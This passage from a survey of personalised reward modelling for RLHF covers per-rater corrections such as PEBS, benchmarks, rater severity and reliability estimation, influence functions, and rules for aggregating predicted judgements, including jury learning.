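Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters by hiding a fifth of the ratings at a time and predicting them from the rest. Fitting one line for all raters gave a typical (root-mean-square) error of 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line for each rater without shrinkage reduced the error to 23.7, and PEBS reduced it to 23.3, which is the 8.58% reduction mentioned earlier. Knowing the rater therefore improved predictions by about two points on a 100-point scale.

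Most of this improvement came from the offset. Correcting it alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting the slope alone reduced it by 0.74%. Correcting the offset still helped when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they contained no information. As in Deng and colleagues' sentiment data, much of the identifier's value came from showing how a person uses the scale.

The gain was smaller in stricter tests. It was 7.55% when Raj predicted each rater's later ratings from earlier ones, and 5.88% when the hidden ratings came from an unseen conversation. Ratings within a conversation probably resemble each other, which makes the random split too easy. In the unseen-conversation test, P-GenRM, a competing method that groups raters around learned prototypes, achieved 8.13%.

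PEBS also needs a few ratings per person before it is useful. With about three, it did worse than one line for everybody, but with five or more it did better. Separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 to match the single line. Overall, shrinkage helped 72% of raters and hurt 28%. Raters with unusual habits and few ratings are at most risk of harm, because the method moves them furthest towards the average. Raj recommends checking whether these raters come mainly from minority groups.

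**Why pair accuracy can't change.** Subtracting a rater's corrected scores for two answers gives

( αₕ r(x, y) + βₕ ) − ( αₕ r(x, y′) + βₕ ) = αₕ ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

The offset cancels when two answers are compared, and a positive slope preserves their order, so the corrected model picks the same answer as the pooled model. One of the 1,394 PRISM raters had a slightly negative slope, but pair accuracy was 68.34% with and without the correction.

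A slope can change how confident the model is about a choice. On held-out pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss fell by 5.7% on average but barely changed for the typical pair. The slopes are a more likely explanation for the gain than Raj's, which is that a minority of raters have unusual offsets, because offsets cancel in this loss too.

The same algebra limits what PEBS can do for a policy that serves one person. Adding an offset to every score shifts the policy's objective by a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy. Multiplying every score by αₕ has the same effect as dividing τ, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original language model, by αₕ. In one of Raj's experiments, a policy trained on uncorrected scores collapsed after moving some distance from the original model, while one trained on corrected scores did not. A change in the effective penalty might be enough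 to explain the difference.

Raj also used the corrected scores to relabel comparisons and then trained new policies on them. Pair accuracy on raters outside the training data rose by 8.8 points with one language model and 12.9 with another. Raj notes that the proof doesn't cover retraining, because the labels change. If Raj relabelled each rater's comparisons using that rater's own correction, the uncorrected scores would have given the same labels, so it is unclear what the correction contributed. Offsets are more obviously useful when developers compare ratings from different people or apply one cut-off to everyone, such as treating any answer rated above 70 as good.

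On PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, PEBS cut the error by 9.66%. On MultiPref, it cut the error by only 0.47%, although Raj's formula had predicted 18%. MultiPref's raters chose from five ordered options, and their choices don't fit the bell curves that the method assumes.

The worst results came from HelpSteer2, which has no rater identifiers. Raj treated its five scoring criteria, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. The reward models in this test had learned to predict coherence scores.

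| Language model | Change in error on coherence with PEBS |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | −42% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | −20%, but not clearly different from zero |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | +59% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | +60% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | +110% |
| Llama-3-8B | +171% |

In the four failures, the reward model's scores had bunched together. Raj presents this as a warning sign, not a proven cause, but it makes sense because a model that gives nearly every answer the same score provides little information for estimating a slope. These failures involve criteria instead of people, so they don't show that PEBS would fail for human raters on the same models. PEBS reduced the error on PRISM and PluriHarms for all three reward models that Raj tried, including one built on a smaller Llama.

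### Identifiers compared with other descriptions of a rater

Developers who can't track individuals could describe raters by their demographics or their answers to a survey. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) compared these options in *When the Majority is Wrong*, using ratings of how offensive online comments were on a scale from 0 to 4. The survey asked raters which kinds of site they used, whether they had seen or been targeted by toxic comments, and whether they considered such comments a problem.

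| Information given with the comment | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Identifier | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and identifier | 0.74 |

On these figures, adding the identifier made predictions worse, both alone and alongside the other information, which seems to contradict Deng and colleagues. But the dataset didn't include identifiers, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned a number to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. They then put that number into the text, an approach that also failed in Deng and colleagues' tests. On the same dataset, jury learning, an earlier method that represents each rater with an embedding, had an error of 0.61 with identifiers and 0.81 without. How a model receives the identifier therefore seems to matter more than whether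 it has one.

Small differences in the table may also be accidents of training. When Fleisig and colleagues gave the model only the rater's gender, the error rose from 0.88 to 1.0. A model can always give a useless input no weight, so an increase of that size must come from the training process. Adding the identifier raised the error by 0.04, a third as much.

Part of the gain from demographics and survey answers may come from identifying individual raters rather than learning how groups differ. Fleisig and colleagues split the data by comment, so the same people could appear in both training and testing, and over 91% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to just one person. A model could therefore use a long description, such as that of a religious parent aged 55 to 64 who uses web forums, to identify a rater whose labels were in the training data.

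Testing on held-out raters removes this possibility. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, did so on six datasets, using half of the raters for training and the other half for testing. They trained a language model to predict a person's ratings from one of these descriptions:

- the person's demographics
- some of their past ratings
- a value profile, which is a short text that another language model writes after reading those past ratings

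One profile described a rater with a high tolerance for offensive language and a narrow definition of toxicity. The researchers measured how useful each profile was by how much it reduced the model's average loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual rating.

Past ratings were the most useful for predicting a rater's judgements. Value profiles, which people can read and correct, preserved over 70% of the improvement on the four larger datasets. Demographics made little difference on most datasets, including one drawn from the same source as Fleisig and colleagues' data. The exception was OpinionQA, a US opinion survey in which political affiliation predicted many answers.

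The two studies of offensive comments also differ in that Sorensen and colleagues reduced the ratings to two categories and used a smaller sample, with 864 raters. Even so, the use of held-out raters is the most likely reason why demographics looked so much weaker. Raj also found that six demographic features explained almost none of the variation in PRISM raters' slopes and offsets. Sorensen and colleagues cite *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that demographics may not correlate with judgements on subjective tasks. Xu and Jurgens say that the influence of demographics depends on the task and is greater for judgements of toxicity than for judgements of whether two words are similar.

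Groups based on people's values predicted ratings better than demographic groups did. Sorensen and colleagues assigned each rater to whichever of a few shared profiles best predicted their past ratings. On DICES, a dataset about toxic chatbot answers, two groups preserved 60% of the benefit of past ratings and predicted ratings better than raters' countries did. One group tolerated offensive language and the other reacted strongly to negativity. The groups didn't match demographic categories, so a survey of age, gender and country would have missed them.

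The most useful information about a rater therefore seems to come from their past judgements, whether a model stores it in an embedding, computes it with an encoder or reads it in a prompt. The language model in Sorensen and colleagues' study was trained to use a rater's past choices, unlike the unmodified models that ignored examples in Barreto and colleagues' simulation.

The evidence is weaker for comparisons between AI answers. PRISM was one of Sorensen and colleagues' two small datasets, with about 8,000 comparisons from 1,400 people. Past ratings seemed to help there too, but the results varied widely with the choice of test raters. For ValuePrism, one of the four larger datasets, the researchers treated thousands of values, rights and duties as the raters instead of individual people.

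### From predicting choices to giving better answers

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can choose the answer that suits a particular user. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and one that avoids them. The table shows how often various models picked the first answer. The last three models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on human comparisons.

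| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| InternLM2-7B, an ordinary reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry model | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

Newer models have since replaced the general-purpose ones in the table. The models in the table also had no information about the user, so their scores show how well a model can pick the preferred answer by general quality alone. They do this quite well partly because the two answers aren't equally good in other respects. Human judges rated the preferred answers 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, depending on the subject, and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55.

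Adding the user's earlier posts to the prompt made the models less accurate. They did better when another model first read the posts and predicted what the user would want covered. When the models were given the true list of points the user wanted covered, their accuracy was nearly perfect, so the hard part is working out what someone wants rather than recognising an answer that provides it.

VPL beat the pooled model by 6 to 10 points in two subjects and trailed it by one point in the third. But the benchmark has only one question per user, so it can't test what a model learns from linking several judgements by the same person. Its makers had to adapt VPL and PAL to this format, and PAL did no better than guessing.

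Developers want accurate reward models because they expect them to produce better answers. *Personalized RewardBench* tests this expectation with six reward models. Each one picked the best of 16 answers from a small language model and was also used to train that language model. Another language model then judged the resulting answers against the users' lists. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers was 0.26 when the reward model picked answers and 0.37 when it was used for training. For two older personalised benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

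Six models are too few to support the paper's claim that this result proves its benchmark predicts policy quality. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The paper's narrow confidence intervals apply to each reward model's accuracy, not to the correlation.

Other researchers have found equally weak links. Raj reports that, in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025), Rezk and colleagues compared reward models' pair accuracy with the accuracy of the resulting policies on Pref-LaMP, a benchmark of personalised preferences. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.08 and 0.31. Ignoring ties, the more accurate of two reward models therefore led to the better policy in 54% to 66% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

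Reward models that aren't personalised have the same problem. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality in a synthetic setting, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. One reason is that pair accuracy measures errors on a fixed set of answers, while a policy tends to produce the answers that the reward model overrates. A gain of less than one point on PRISM is therefore weak evidence that users would get better answers.

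## Using the model to examine raters and their influence

A rater-conditioned model contains an estimate of how each rater judges, so developers can use it to study the raters as well as to predict them. They may want to know a rater's severity (how low the rater's scores tend to be), use of the scale, reliability and taste. Developers can estimate all four from ratings, but mainly reliability and taste from comparisons, because a severe rater marks down both answers alike.

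A rater's weights in a model with shared features are easier to interpret than a learned embedding. The direction of the weights represents the rater's taste, and their size partly represents reliability. The numbers in a learned embedding have no fixed meaning, so developers have to score the same answers with different raters' embeddings and see how the scores change.

### Severity and use of the scale

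In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each rater's error rates when nobody knows the correct answers. The method estimates the answers from everyone's labels, uses them to estimate how often each rater is wrong, then re-estimates the answers by giving more weight to accurate raters, repeating these steps until the estimates settle. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) point out in *NUTMEG* that this method and its successors count any disagreement with the consensus as an error.

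The Rasch model comes from educational testing. It gives a student's chance of answering a question correctly as σ(ability − difficulty), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a student and a question in place of two answers. The many-facet version adds the person who marks the work. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) apply it to scores from OpenAI's summarisation project:

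log( Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁ ) = θ − δ − ρ − tₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives score k, θ is the quality of the summary, and ρ is the rater's severity. δ is the difficulty of the criterion, which is higher when good scores on it are rare, and tₖ is the rater's threshold for moving from score k − 1 to score k. If one rater is equally likely to give a summary a 6 or a 7, a rater with the same thresholds but a severity 1 point higher is 2.7 times as likely to give it a 6 as a 7.

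The thresholds describe how a rater uses the scale. Take a three-point scale and a summary of middling quality. A rater with thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5 gives it the middle score 45% of the time, while one with thresholds of −2 and 2 does so 79% of the time. Widely spaced thresholds are therefore a sign of someone who avoids the ends of the scale. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but its own measure of this habit agrees with the arithmetic.)

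The data consist of 6,312 sets of scores from 15 raters, who judged summaries of 639 news articles on seven-point scales for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including people, language models and a rule that copied the article's first three sentences. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, and raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also stayed near the middle of the scale.

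T5 had the highest raw average among the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then the larger of OpenAI's models trained with human feedback. After the correction for rater effects, two models trained with human feedback ranked above every other source, including the human writers. The raters who scored the larger of the two had been unusually severe.

The new ranking is less certain than the finding that raters differ. A simpler model with no rater terms had already moved the larger human-feedback model from third to second, so the rater correction does not explain the whole change. Most raters who scored an article scored all 19 summaries of it, so a severe rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a joint model, so they fitted each source separately. Each fit has its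 own zero point, and they describe no step that puts the fits on a common scale. They call the results a proof of concept.

Any such correction needs raters who score some of the same items. If only one person scores a batch of summaries, low scores could mean that the rater is harsh or that the summaries are bad. The correction also treats severity as an error to remove, as do Raj's offsets for PRISM raters, but a harsh rater may be applying the instructions more strictly than their colleagues.

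### Reading a rater's taste

Developers need named features to describe taste. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) present a method for finding them in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, or WIMHF. For each pair of answers, they convert both texts into vectors and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a short list of features. It has 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active on a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when the first answer has more of it and negative when the second does.

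A language model is given five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and WIMHF keeps the feature only if the results correlate with the feature's values. WIMHF has not used the raters' choices so far. Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model instead learns its features from those choices, so the features may have no everyday name.

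WIMHF next estimates how each feature affects choices. On Community Alignment, which has rater identifiers, it fits a separate weight for each rater:

P(first answer wins) = σ( a + wₕz + cℓ )

Here z is the value of the feature and wₕ is rater h's weight on it. The model includes ℓ, the difference in length between the answers, so that a preference for long answers isn't mistaken for a preference for the feature. The constants a and c are the same for all raters. The model assumes that the raters' weights follow a bell curve, whose width shows how much the weights vary between raters.

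| Feature of the answer | Average weight | Spread between raters | Raters who lean the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Prose instead of an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
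| No discussion of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

The 18% is Movva and colleagues' estimate, and the other percentages follow from the bell curves. Raters differed most about layout. Nearly two-fifths of raters lean against the average on food, but hardly anyone has a strong preference, so the disagreement has little effect. The weight on paragraphs also varied with age, gender and education, and the weight on cultural or spiritual reflections varied with politics.

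These weights predict choices but don't show why raters made them. Answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, and the examples suggested that this was because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to mark down answers that emphasise sustainability even when it is relevant.

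Some evidence suggests that the features match the reasons raters give for their choices. Some raters in Community Alignment explained in writing why they chose an answer. In a sample of 5,000 comparisons, a language model matched 60.4% of these explanations to at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

Movva and colleagues found that the readable features also predict judgements less accurately than an ordinary fine-tuned reward model, with an average AUC of 0.672 against 0.766 over five datasets. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, so guessing scores 0.5. Giving individual raters their own weight on paragraphs, fitted to 16 of their conversations, raised AUC by up to 1.1%. Community Alignment had too few judgements per person to fit many weights at once, so the method shows fairly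 reliably how raters differ as a group but gives only a partial picture of any individual.

### Swapping, removing and reweighting raters

Once a model can predict each rater's judgements, developers can ask what a panel would have preferred with different members. The earlier example of a brief answer and a warm one shows how. Rater A scores the brief answer 1.5 points higher, rater B scores it 1.5 points lower, and rater C, after the one fitting step, scores it 1 point lower. If the panel's score gap is the average of its members' gaps, the changes look like this:

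| Panel | Score gap | Predicted chance of preferring the brief answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 50% |
| A and C (B swapped out) | 0.25 | 56% |
| A, counted twice, and B | 0.5 | 62% |
| A alone (B removed) | 1.5 | 82% |

These calculations need no new labels or training, so developers could repeat them for every rater and every pair. A rater whose removal reverses many decisions has a lot of influence. This influence isn't evidence of poor work, since removing almost any rater can reverse a decision when the panel is closely divided. The results also depend on the rule for combining the scores.

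A more basic limitation is that B's influence stays in the model after rater B is removed from the panel. B's judgements helped to train the shared features and, in a design like P-RLHF, the whole language model. To find out what the reward model would have been like without B, developers have to delete B's judgements and train it again.

The predictions may also be wrong. The best model in Cai and colleagues' tests correctly predicted only 64.9% of new PRISM raters' choices, so a predicted reversal on one pair is weak evidence of what the substitute would have chosen. Totals over many pairs are more reliable, as long as the model's errors aren't all in the same direction.

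Researchers have also changed real labels directly. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters and recounted the majority verdicts, but did not train a reward model on the remaining labels. Movva and colleagues did retrain one, and their results show that a small, consistent set of labels can have a large effect, though they selected labels by feature instead of by rater. On LMArena, where members of the public vote on chatbot answers, voters tended to prefer harmful answers to refusals. Reversing the 1,000 labels on which this feature was strongest raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and barely changed its accuracy on other subjects.

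### The influence of a single label

Influence functions estimate what retraining would do without actually retraining. They start from a finished model and ask how its error on a separate validation set would change if one training label counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) apply them to reward models in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*:

influence of label i = −∇L · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

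The gradient ∇ℓᵢ shows how the loss on label i changes with the model's parameters, and therefore which way training on that label moves them. The matrix H measures how strongly the rest of the training data constrain the parameters. ∇L is the gradient of the validation loss, so the product shows whether the label's effect on the parameters makes validation predictions better or worse. A positive influence means the label makes them worse.

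The approximation works well for deleting a single label but less well for removing a prolific rater, because each deletion changes the effect of the next. In a model with one parameter, if 60 of 100 labels favour answer A over answer B, the fitted score gap is 0.405. The formula predicts that deleting one label for B will raise the gap by 0.025, and refitting gives the same figure. If one rater supplied 20 of the labels for B, adding up their influences predicts a rise of 0.5, but refitting without those labels raises the gap by 0.69.

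Influence functions don't need rater identifiers, so Min and colleagues could test them on Anthropic's HH data. In a training set of 15,000 comparisons, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, then looked for the reversed labels using a validation set in which the better answers were short. The method reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with about 0.6 for other methods that rank labels by how suspicious they look. For labels altered to favour flattering or overly agreeable answers, its AUC was 0.711.

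They also examined 100 original labels that the method considered most harmful and 100 chosen at random. Human judges found 47 wrong labels in the first group and 13 in the second. Of the other labels in the first group, 38 were correct and 15 were ties. The method is therefore useful for deciding which labels to check, but deleting everything it flags would be a mistake.

The validation set largely determines which labels look harmful. When examples from HelpSteer2 replaced those from HH, the AUC for finding length bias fell to 0.620. A validation set of concise answers will also make a rater who sincerely likes detail look like a source of errors.

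Another of the paper's experiments makes this assumption explicit. It simulates two raters, Alice and Bob, who give different weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and it defines Alice as the expert. Min and colleagues use her labels to find which of Bob's labels help or harm the model, then adjust Bob's weights accordingly, which raises his agreement with Alice by 15.8%. This is useful training if Alice knows better, but if the two merely have different tastes, it replaces Bob's preferences with hers.

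### Telling carelessness from taste

It is hard to tell a poor rater from an unusual one without an expert to define the right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that the usual ways of checking raters don't work for preference data, because raters differ and comparisons have no true label.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam*, by Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), shows how much estimates of rater reliability depend on assuming one correct ranking. It estimates the items' scores together with a reliability β for each rater, which multiplies the gap between two items' scores, as in the approach that Liu, Shi and Sun review. β is 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for one who clicks at random, and as low as −1 for an "adversarial" rater who tends to pick the worse item. The algorithm alternates between updating the reliabilities and the scores, and needs no questions with known answers.

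The approach works when a correct ranking exists. Shejole and colleagues' main real dataset contains 250,249 judgements by 4,091 workers about which of two photographed people is older. Their method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.01% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The gain may be small partly because the dataset's makers had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. When the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all workers, their method performed much better than the ordinary model.

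The same method could do harm when applied to matters of taste. Suppose that seven raters like long answers and three like short ones, as in Li and colleagues' simulation. The model has only one ranking, so if it ranks long answers higher, it gives the three who like short answers a negative reliability. Whenever one of them chooses a short answer, the model then counts that choice as evidence that the long answer is better.

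It is impossible to tell from the labels alone which group is adversarial, because changing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves all the predictions the same. Identifying the group requires a further assumption, such as a prior belief that most raters are reliable. Shejole and colleagues' result is about ranking items that have a true order. They leave the use of such methods in RLHF to future work, so the extension to reward models is still a proposal.

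One remedy is to allow more than one correct answer. Ivey and colleagues' method, NUTMEG, estimates a separate true label for each group of raters and counts a rater's disagreement as noise only when it is with their own group. In simulations with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, its estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that assumes one true label for everybody. But NUTMEG needs each rater's group membership as an input, and a rater whose taste differs from their group's still looks careless. Demographic groups may be a poor choice for ratings of AI answers, since Raj found that demographics explained almost none of the differences in PRISM raters' scores.

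A model with a separate set of weights for each rater doesn't need groups, but its weights can be ambiguous too. A rater who clicks at random should get weights near zero, but so should an attentive rater whose choices depend on something the features don't measure, such as whether the answer is correct.

### What repeated questions can reveal

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous choices between two answers can't separate stable disagreement from random variation, however many labels there are. Asking the same rater the same question twice can. The table shows three populations that all split evenly between answers A and B:

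| How raters choose | Two different raters disagree | One rater contradicts themselves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Half favour A and half B, and each picks their favourite 75% of the time | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5 points |
| Half always pick A and half always pick B | 50% | 0% | 50 points |

An anonymous dataset looks the same in all three cases. If A counts as 1 and B as −1, the difference in the final column is exactly half the variance across raters of each rater's average choice. It therefore measures how much of the disagreement is stable.

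Repeats still can't show whether someone who picks at random is torn between the answers or has no preference. To show the difference, raters need an option such as "no preference". Saravanan and colleagues tested their rules only on synthetic data, where developers had to decide whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the answer or ask for more information. Only repeats combined with a "no preference" option reliably led to the right decision.

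Measuring this for a single question takes many repeats. For a case like those in the simulations, the paper's formula requires about 9,000 repeated pairs of answers to guarantee the right decision with 95% confidence. That is a cautious upper limit, and the simulations used at most 64, but even 64 is far more than developers could collect for every comparison, so they would have to repeat a small sample of questions or pool similar ones.

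The proof also assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given their underlying preference. A rater who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are. A rater who always clicks on the left will also look perfectly consistent, unless the responses being compared swap sides the second time.

A rater can be consistent and still be wrong. One who makes the same factual mistake each time passes the consistency test, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one who consistently misreads "helpful" does too. To find such misreadings, they suggest asking raters how they interpret the instructions, or testing statistically whether a question works differently in different groups. Finding a factual mistake takes someone who knows the subject.

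The right response to a rater's unexpected answers depends on their cause. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends retraining, advising or filtering out raters who don't follow instructions, and changing or removing the data when an item contains too little information for anyone to judge. Neither remedy is appropriate when raters simply differ in taste. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, developers have to decide whether to remove a rater who gives too many unexpected answers. If they remove raters without repeating questions or using other checks to find the cause, they may remove the people whose preferences the model most needs to learn.

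### When a rater's judgements change

Using a single embedding or set of weights for a rater assumes that they judge in much the same way throughout. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests, however, that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material may change what raters reward, for example by making them favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper sets out a plan for testing this hypothesis but reports no measured change in any rater.

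The paper argues that if a share f of the labels comes from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall chance rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50% preference becomes 53%, and the fitted gap between the two answers' scores rises from 0 to 0.12. Training the policy can magnify this shift. If the penalty τ for moving away from the original language model is 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of giving the favoured answer are multiplied by about 3.3.

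Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift, and shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group, and provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters would. Checks based on agreement could miss the shift, because the raters may agree with one another.

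Most public reports of psychological strain concern content moderators and people who label unsafe material, and nobody has shown that this strain affects preference judgements. Testing the paper's most direct prediction, that raters' preference for validating answers grows with exposure, requires records that only the companies and their contractors hold.

Developers could partly test this hypothesis with rater identifiers and timestamps, by checking whether a person's choices drift during a session or whether many raters change at once after a new policy or a surge of distressing prompts. The hypothesis would be weaker if these changes disappeared after accounting for the topics, the language model and the instructions. Repeating a question weeks later could also reveal a change, whereas two answers from the same bad afternoon may agree and be mistaken for a stable preference.

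## Combining predicted judgements into one decision

A rater-conditioned reward model predicts each rater's judgement but doesn't determine whose judgement to follow. A chatbot can sometimes avoid this choice by giving different users different answers. But a website that has to keep or remove a comment, or a developer who trains one policy for everybody, needs an aggregation rule, which turns several predicted judgements into one decision.

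Pooled training also applies such a rule, although developers rarely choose it on purpose. Training on every label leads roughly to Borda count. Training on majority votes leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats by majority, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). In the earlier example with two groups of raters, B had the highest Borda count, but A would win under the Copeland rule because 60% of raters preferred it to each of the other answers. Replacing several labels with a majority vote therefore changes the winner in this example, even though it may look like routine data cleaning. With a separate prediction for each rater, developers can at least see which rule they are using and try another.

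### One set of scores, three winners

Suppose that a model predicts the following scores for three answers:

| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean | Minimum | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.33 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 | 5 | 0 |

C has the highest mean score, because rater 3 gains 9 points from having C instead of A while the other two lose 4 each. A wins by pairwise majority, since raters 1 and 2 prefer it to both alternatives. B has the highest minimum score, so it is the best choice if the goal is to avoid leaving any rater badly off. Better predictions wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the three rules choose differently even when every score is correct.

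The rules also need different kinds of information. A mean makes sense only if a point is worth the same to every rater. If rater 3 kept the same order but used a narrower part of the scale, scoring the answers 4, 6 and 7, A would have the highest mean, but the majority winner would not change.

The minimum is even less reliable when the scores come from comparisons, because comparisons reveal only the differences between a rater's scores. Adding 10 points to all of rater 3's scores would fit the comparisons equally well. C would still have the highest mean, but A would now have the highest minimum. Developers who want to protect the worst-off rater therefore need a way to set each rater's zero point, such as direct ratings or a reference answer scored as zero for everyone.

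### Averaging the raters or averaging their judgements

A tempting shortcut is to average the raters' embeddings and run the model once. In the reward-feature model this gives the correct mean score, because the score is a weighted sum:

½( φ·w₁ + φ·w₂ ) = φ·½( w₁ + w₂ )

The shortcut generally fails in models such as P-RLHF and VPL, which pass the rater's vector through non-linear layers. The two coffee drinkers from earlier have embeddings of −1 (iced) and 1 (hot). Suppose a model gives 10 points to coffee at a person's favourite temperature and 0 to anything else. Averaging the two drinkers' scores gives 5 points each to iced and hot coffee and 0 to lukewarm. Averaging their embeddings gives 0, which represents someone who isn't on the panel and whose favourite is lukewarm coffee, so lukewarm gets 10 points and the others get 0.

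An averaged embedding may also lie far from any the model was trained on, so the model's output for it could be almost arbitrary. P-RLHF avoids this problem by training its generic vector directly.

Even with a linear model, developers have to decide whether to average scores, probabilities or votes. Suppose one rater's scores favour an answer by 4 points, and two other raters' scores go against it by 1.5 points each. The average gap is 0.33 points in the answer's favour, which corresponds to a 58% chance of preferring it. But the three raters' own chances of preferring it are 98%, 18% and 18%, which average 45%. If each rater votes for the answer they are more likely to choose, this one loses by two votes to one. Averaging scores gives the most influence to the rater with the largest gap, whether that gap comes from strong feeling or only from very consistent choices.

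### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets developers choose which kinds of people should decide whether an online comment is toxic. The system then predicts how a jury of such people would rate each comment.

The training data contain 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters each judged at least 20 comments and reported details such as their gender, race, age and politics. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two raters of the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time.

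The architecture combines a text classifier with a recommender system, the kind of model that predicts how a viewer will rate a film. BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, turns the comment into a vector. The system joins this vector to an embedding for the individual rater and embeddings for the groups the rater belongs to. A Deep & Cross Network then predicts one rating from the combined vector. Its cross layers multiply inputs together, which can capture interactions such as how a rater's politics changes their reaction to a certain kind of comment, while its dense layers pick up less regular patterns.

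When the model has few ratings from one person, the group embeddings let it learn from everyone in that person's group. The individual embedding records how the person differs from the group. Gordon and colleagues trained all the parts together for two passes through the data, then froze BERTweet, which overfits quickly, and trained the rest for eight more passes.

They tested the system on 5,000 new comments, though not on new raters:

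| Information about the rater | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary classifier) | 0.90 |
| Groups only | 0.81 |
| Groups and identifier | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement came from the identifiers. The full model's errors were also more similar across groups. They were 0.62 for Asian raters and 0.65 for Black raters, compared with 0.83 and 1.12 for the ordinary classifier.

To test predictions for whole panels, the researchers used about 550 comments that ten people had rated. They averaged the ten predictions and compared the result with the average of the ten real ratings. The error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. Knowing who is on a small panel can therefore help a developer even if they only want to predict its average rating.

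To draw a jury, the developer fills a set of seats, usually twelve, by describing who should sit in each one. A description can be broad, such as "a woman", or combine several characteristics. For each seat, the system draws a real rater from the dataset who fits the description. It predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings. It repeats this process 100 times and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict.

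Repeating the draw keeps one unusual juror, or one bad prediction, from deciding the outcome. It doesn't help if the model's predictions for most members of a group are wrong in the same direction. The 100 results also show how much the verdict depends on the draw. If 85 juries call a comment toxic and 15 don't, a different jury fitting the same description could have reached a different decision.

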